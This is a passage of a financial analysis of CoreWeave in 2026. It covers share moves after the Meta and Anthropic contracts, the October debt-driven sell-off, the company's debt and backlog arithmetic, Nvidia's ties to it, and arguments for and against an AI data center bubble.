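The April 8 and 9 prices come from Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026), the May prices from Twelve Data's *Historical data*, and the November 12 price from Equibles' company statistics page, *CoreWeave, Inc*. The October 16 and December 4 prices are calculated from reported percentage changes. Even the May high was well below CoreWeave's record close of $183.58, set in 2025.

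### What the Meta deal added in April

CoreWeave's shares rose $3.10, or 3.5%, on April 9. The company has roughly 550 million shares, so its market value rose by about $1.7 billion. CoreWeave would probably have gained something anyway, because the S&P 500 rose 0.6% that day and an index of chip makers rose 2.1%. Subtracting the chip index's gain leaves about $0.7 billion attributable to news about CoreWeave alone, while subtracting the S&P 500's gain leaves about $1.4 billion.

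That is a believable value for the contract. Based on the earlier estimate from the March loan, CoreWeave would earn about $3 billion before tax on the $21 billion commitment over five years, after interest and assuming the used machines are worth nothing. Most of that profit is years away and depends on CoreWeave delivering on time, so it is worth much less than $3 billion to investors today.

The convertible note sale makes the estimate less certain. Buyers of such notes often protect themselves by betting against the company's shares, which pushes the price down. CoreWeave's shares climbed to $92.64 soon after the market opened, then dropped to $88.46 by mid-morning, according to Martin's *CoreWeave Doubles Down on Meta, Data Center Partnership* (2026), which also reported the note sale. Most other shares were also down that morning because of fighting in the Middle East, and recovered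 around midday on news of planned talks between Israel and Lebanon. About 65 million CoreWeave shares changed hands that day, two and a half times the usual number, according to The Motley Fool's *Stock Market Today, April 9* (2026).

The deal can explain even less of Meta's gain. Meta's shares rose 2.6% to $628.39, adding about $40 billion to the company's value, nearly twice the price of the contract. Investors were also buying shares in other large AI spenders. Amazon rose 5.6% after its chief executive defended heavy AI investment in his annual letter to shareholders. Meta's shares had just risen 7% on the release of its AI model Muse Spark, according to Semafor's *Meta races to catch up to AI giants with new model* (2026).

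CoreWeave's shares rose 11% the next day, three times their gain after the Meta deal, when it announced a contract to supply Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave's AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026). Intrator called it a "multibillion-dollar contract" but gave no figure. Investors may have valued a new customer more than a larger order from an existing one, since Meta had already placed a $14.2 billion order in September. They may also have expected more contracts after seeing two in two days.

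By May 6 the shares had risen 55% from their price before the Meta announcement. They then lost 17% in two days, most of it after the first-quarter results.

CoreWeave's shares lost far more in July, on reports that Meta planned to sell spare capacity, than they had gained from Meta's order in April. On July 1, CoreWeave fell 13.9% and Nebius fell 17%, while Meta rose 8.8%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta shares jump 9% on reported plan to offer AI infrastructure services* (2026). CoreWeave lost about $14 a share, more than four times its gain on April 9. The plan did not change what Meta owed under its contracts, but Raghunath (2026) argued in *CoreWeave Stock Plummets 14% on Reports of Meta Entering the Cloud* that investors were already looking past the existing $100 billion backlog to the next $100 billion, for which Meta might now compete.

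### The sell-off in October and November

The autumn decline in share prices began with companies that had borrowed to fund their AI buildouts. On October 8, CoreWeave was down 7%, Nebius 6% and Oracle 5%, while shares in cloud software companies barely moved, according to *CoreWeave Sinks 7% as Financed AI Buildout Names Sell Off* (Moadel, 2026).

Investors sold CoreWeave's bonds heavily on October 13 and 14. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya posted a chart of the rising yield on one of the bonds, and Elon Musk replied "Yikes". On October 14, CoreWeave's shares fell about 15.5%. The selling spread to companies with similar debts and to their suppliers, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Shares of Oracle, neoclouds drop on CoreWeave debt concerns*.

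| Company | Connection with AI data centers | Fall on October 14 |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Neocloud | 15.5% |
| Dell | Sells servers to neoclouds | 11.3% |
| DigitalOcean, TeraWulf and Hut 8 | Rent out computing systems or data center space | More than 10% each |
| Oracle | General cloud provider that has borrowed heavily to build | 8.8% |
| AMD | Designs GPUs and other chips | 5.7% |

CoreWeave's shares and bonds fell again the next day. Reuters' *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026) described the situation as one of the deepest crises of confidence yet in the AI construction boom. By October 16, the chip makers' index had fallen for eight trading days in a row, its longest losing streak since October 2008, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Shares Fall 0.4% as Nasdaq Climbs After AI Selloff* (2026).

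Rising interest rates were one cause. On the morning of October 14, a report showed that US consumer prices had risen faster than expected in September, and the yield on ten-year government bonds briefly passed 5.3%. Higher rates hurt CoreWeave directly because some of its loans have floating rates and it has to keep borrowing. Government yields had come back down by the end of the day, as Phillips and Peck (2026) noted in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, but CoreWeave's shares had not recovered. Phillips and Peck found the immediate trigger hard to identify.

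Concern about CoreWeave's own debts explains much more of the rise in its bond yields than general interest rates do. By its October peak, the yield on ten-year government bonds had risen about one percentage point from its April 9 level of 4.29%, while the yield on CoreWeave's April notes had risen more than six points. General interest rates therefore account for perhaps a sixth of the increase, and the rest reflects what investors thought about CoreWeave and companies like it. Reuters reported that the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt implied a nearly 63% chance of default within five years, up from about 30% a year earlier.

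Investors also had to absorb a steady flow of new debt from CoreWeave. The amount the company owed rose by nearly a third in three months, from $35.6 billion at the end of June to $46.9 billion.

Debt also made CoreWeave's shares fall by a larger percentage than the value of the whole business. On October 9, the shares were worth about $46 billion and the company owed a similar amount, so the whole business was valued at roughly $93 billion. If investors had valued it 12% lower and still expected lenders to be repaid in full, the shares would have lost a quarter of their value, which is about what they lost over the following week.

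Goldman Sachs recommended buying CoreWeave's shares on October 19, arguing that the company had an advantage over other neoclouds while capacity was scarce. The shares rose more than 7% during the day but closed 0.4% lower, although most AI-related shares gained.

CoreWeave's shares recovered briefly after it reported third-quarter results on November 10. Revenue was about 3% higher than analysts expected, and the shares rose more than 5% in late trading. By November 12 they were about 22% above the previous Friday's price, but they fell 6% the next day.

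The second fall was less specific to CoreWeave. The Dow Jones index of large American companies lost 8% in the week ending November 20 as selling spread beyond AI companies, EconoTimes reported in an item listed with *CoreWeave Falls 12.23% as AI-Linked Shares Retreat Alongside Major Indexes* (2026). By November 25, CoreWeave's shares had fallen 54% from their April 9 close, while Meta's had fallen only 3%, to $609.89.

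CoreWeave's shares then rose 28% in the week or so to December 3, as banks found eager buyers for the Dalton loan and the wider market recovered. The next day they fell 12.2%, and Oracle fell 9.4%. Such swings make a single day's share price a poor guide to how investors judged the Meta deal.

### A definition of a bubble that facts could settle

People often call something a bubble because its price rose and then fell, and by that standard CoreWeave's shares have already been through at least one. The more important claim about an AI bubble is that companies are building data centers that can never earn back their cost.

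Building AI data centers is a bubble, in this sense, if the machines as a whole earn less over their working lives than they cost to buy, run and finance. It will take years to know for sure, but rental prices give an early indication. On the earlier estimates, new equipment at CoreWeave needs to earn about $13 million a year per megawatt to break even in its first full year. In November, CoreWeave reportedly quoted $20 million to $25 million for long contracts. Prices for new contracts would have to fall by at least a third from those levels before machines bought at today's cost started losing money. Idle machines and customers renegotiating their contracts would also be signs of a bubble.

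Under this definition, whether AI is in a bubble is a separate question from whether a particular company can meet its obligations, though the October coverage often mixed the two. CoreWeave could go bankrupt even if AI data centers are a good investment, because it might be unable to refinance a loan in a bad month. Meta could also keep paying CoreWeave under this deal even if the industry were in a bubble.

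### The case that it is a bubble

CoreWeave has to spend money long before its contracts bring in revenue. It expects its capital expenditure to be nearly three times its revenue in 2026. At the end of March, it expected to earn 36% of its contracted revenue within two years and 75% within four. Agrawal called this "near-term weighted", but according to an article carried by the brokerage Webull, about two-thirds of the money would not arrive until after March 2028. CoreWeave has to pay interest and repay loans in the meantime, so it depends on investors continuing to lend.

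That dependence was the main worry in October. John Atkins, who covers corporate bonds at the research firm PitchBook, told Phillips and Peck that investors disliked "speculative borrowing that will need to be refinanced at punishingly high rates". Luis Alvarado of the Wells Fargo Investment Institute told CNBC on October 14 that CoreWeave's balance sheet was "relatively bad" even compared with other neoclouds. These fears can be self-fulfilling. If lenders demand 16%, new projects earn less or lose money, CoreWeave builds fewer of them, and its revenue grows too slowly to service its existing debt.

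Critics quoted by Reuters said that chips lose value as new generations arrive, so neoclouds must soon spend heavily to replace them. Most of the cost of an AI data center is in chips that may be worth very little after six years, while a railway or a fiber-optic cable can still be useful decades after its first owner goes bankrupt. Lenders to AI data centers therefore have less time to wait for demand to recover.

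CoreWeave also sells to a small group of customers in the same business. Intrator told CNBC in April that no customer would now bring in more than 35% of sales, according to Maliarenko (2026). Having several large customers protects CoreWeave if one of them fails, but much less if Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all discover at about the same time that they have ordered too much. Developers that spend more than they earn pay partly with investors' money, so their orders could shrink when investors lose interest.

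### Nvidia as supplier, investor and customer

Nvidia sells CoreWeave its GPUs, owns part of the company and rents computing capacity from it. In September 2025, CoreWeave disclosed that Nvidia had also agreed to buy, through April 2032, capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to others. The order was initially worth $6.3 billion. In November 2026, Intrator named Nvidia among the hardware partners he expected to help meet CoreWeave's 2027 funding needs, according to Wheatley.

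Critics worry that Nvidia's investments in its own customers make demand for GPUs look stronger than it is. If Nvidia invests $2 billion in a neocloud that spends it all on Nvidia chips, Nvidia reports $2 billion of sales paid for with its own money. If Nvidia then rents the chips back, the neocloud reports revenue too, even though neither company has yet found an outside user. Investors who see both companies growing may lend the neocloud more money to buy more chips.

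Nvidia's investments in CoreWeave are too small to explain most of CoreWeave's growth. The $2 billion it invested in January 2026 was about 5% of what CoreWeave expected to spend that year. Nvidia also does not depend very heavily on CoreWeave. Even if all of CoreWeave's third-quarter capital expenditure had gone to Nvidia, it would have been about 13% of Nvidia's data center sales for roughly the same three months.

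Nvidia's support could matter more than those figures suggest, because lenders and other investors may accept more risk if they expect Nvidia to rescue an important customer. Nvidia has good reasons to help, but CoreWeave would need help most if demand for GPUs collapsed, and Nvidia would then be under the most pressure itself.

The Meta deal is not circular in this way. Most of what CoreWeave spends on the machines goes to Nvidia, but Meta pays mainly with advertising revenue, so its payments don't depend on Nvidia investing in anyone.

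### The case that it is not

Customers were using or waiting for nearly everything CoreWeave could build. Raghunath reported in July that CoreWeave had largely sold out its capacity for 2026 and was quickly filling 2027. CoreWeave had signed more than $40 billion of new commitments in the first quarter. Fortune (2026) also reported Zuckerberg's July remark about high offers for Meta's capacity. His remark is better evidence of a shortage than a similar one from Intrator, because Meta buys capacity.

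A shortage does not rule out a bubble. Customers who fear missing out may reserve more capacity than they will use, and capacity can look scarce until several large buyers change their minds. During the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, internet use kept growing, but many companies that had borrowed to lay cables went bankrupt because they built too much too soon.

CoreWeave's best answer to concerns about aging chips is that it has started to rent out GPUs whose original loans it has repaid. In November, its managers estimated that renewing contracts for these machines could add almost $4 billion of yearly revenue from 2027 renewals, and that 2028 renewals could raise the total to nearly $10 billion, with no new capital expenditure, according to a summary by Equibles. CoreWeave expects total revenue of about $13 billion in 2026. If the renewals happen at close to the prices the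 estimate assumes, the critics are wrong about how fast the chips lose value. But the estimate relies on prices staying high for two years, and much of the new capacity being built will open in that time.

Intrator defended the company's debts in a memo to staff on October 14. He wrote that the market sometimes "misunderstands and acts irrationally" and that the backlog "more than supports all of our debt obligations".

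His statement about the backlog is correct, but only for CoreWeave's existing debts. The backlog was $132.5 billion at the end of September, two weeks before the memo.

| | Rough amount |
|---|---|
| Backlog | $132.5 billion |
| Less money customers had already paid | −$10 billion |
| Less running costs, at 43% of revenue | −$57 billion |
| Cash still to come | $65.5 billion |
| Less debt at the end of September | −$46.9 billion |
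| Less interest, if CoreWeave repays that debt evenly over five years | −$9 billion |
| Left over | About $9 billion |

The 43% is the share of revenue that went to running costs in the first half of 2026, calculated from the profit figures Equibles lists. On these assumptions, CoreWeave could repay everything it owed and have a little left. However, it has not yet bought many of the machines it needs to earn the backlog. Analysts expect about $46 billion of capital expenditure in 2027, five times that remainder. Some of that spending will serve contracts CoreWeave has not signed yet, which would bring in additional revenue, but CoreWeave cannot complete its current orders without raising more money.

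The Dalton loan showed that CoreWeave could still borrow. Investors ordered more than twice the amount on offer, barely a week after the company's shares and bonds had reached their lows. Investors sometimes order more than they want because they expect to receive only part of it, so true demand was probably lower. It was still strong enough for CoreWeave to cut the interest rate.

The Dalton lenders' confidence is weak evidence about the safety of CoreWeave's ordinary debts. Large orders for debt don't rule out a bubble either, because easy lending usually helps bubbles grow.

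### How the bubble argument applies to Meta's contract

Meta could easily afford to pay even if demand for AI collapsed, because its revenue comes mostly from advertising. A collapse might leave a company that sells only AI unable to pay. The average annual cost of the $21 billion commitment is roughly 5% of Meta's revenue in a single quarter, the third quarter of 2026.

Meta's willingness to pay depends partly on the market price of similar capacity. If similar machines were available for half the price in 2029, Meta would still owe the agreed fees, but it would have a strong reason to enforce every service requirement and reject late deliveries. It might also offer CoreWeave new orders in return for lower prices on the old ones. In a shortage, Meta would want to keep the contract because it could not easily replace the capacity.

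The worry about aging chips mostly doesn't apply to the secured loans, which CoreWeave should finish repaying at about the time Meta's payments end. Its unsecured notes are much more exposed, because many of its current machines will be old when the notes mature.

A collapse in demand would therefore probably threaten the Meta deal first through CoreWeave's finances. In a hypothetical scenario, rental prices halve in 2028. Meta keeps paying, but CoreWeave earns less from short contracts and renewals, and some weaker customers stop paying. CoreWeave then cannot sell new notes and has too little cash to finish the last batches of Meta's machines. Meta would owe nothing for undelivered machines, so CoreWeave would receive less than the expected $21 billion despite Meta's excellent credit.

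Much of the evidence from 2026 bears on just one of the two companies.

| Evidence | What it affects | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Other companies offer Meta more for its capacity than it paid | Meta's willingness to pay | Helps, as long as the shortage lasts |
| Meta plans to sell spare capacity | Meta's willingness to pay | Helps, because Meta can use or resell more capacity; it may lower CoreWeave's future prices |
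| Meta's free cash flow turned negative in the third quarter | Meta's willingness to pay | Hurts slightly; Meta still held $82.4 billion in cash and securities |
| Developers finish buildings late | CoreWeave's ability to deliver | Hurts |
| CoreWeave must repay about $11 billion of debt in 2027 | CoreWeave's ability to refinance | Hurts |
| CoreWeave's unsecured notes yield far more than in April | CoreWeave's ability to refinance | Hurts |
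| Investors order more than twice the amount of the Dalton loan | CoreWeave's ability to deliver and refinance | Helps for machines with a customer like Meta |
| Musk's reply to the bond chart | Neither | None by itself |
| Nvidia invests in companies that buy its chips | Neither, as far as Meta's payments are concerned | May help CoreWeave raise money elsewhere |

The share price determines how much of the company CoreWeave must give up to raise money without borrowing, but it does not affect what Meta owes. At the May 6 closing price, CoreWeave could have raised $3 billion by selling about 22 million shares. At the November 25 price, it would have had to sell about 70 million, or roughly an eighth of the company.

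On December 7, news came that the trading firm Jane Street would invest exactly that amount. *CoreWeave says it has funded its AI cloud contracts through 2027* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the firm agreed to buy $3 billion of CoreWeave shares and warrants, which are rights to buy more shares later at a set price. It paid $60 each, about 25% above the closing share price on December 4, although the warrants make a direct comparison difficult. CoreWeave said it had now funded its existing contracts through 2027. If so, it is much less likely to run out of money before it can install Meta's first machines than bond prices in November implied. New contracts will still need new funding, and many of CoreWeave's older debts fall due long before Meta makes its last payment in 2032.
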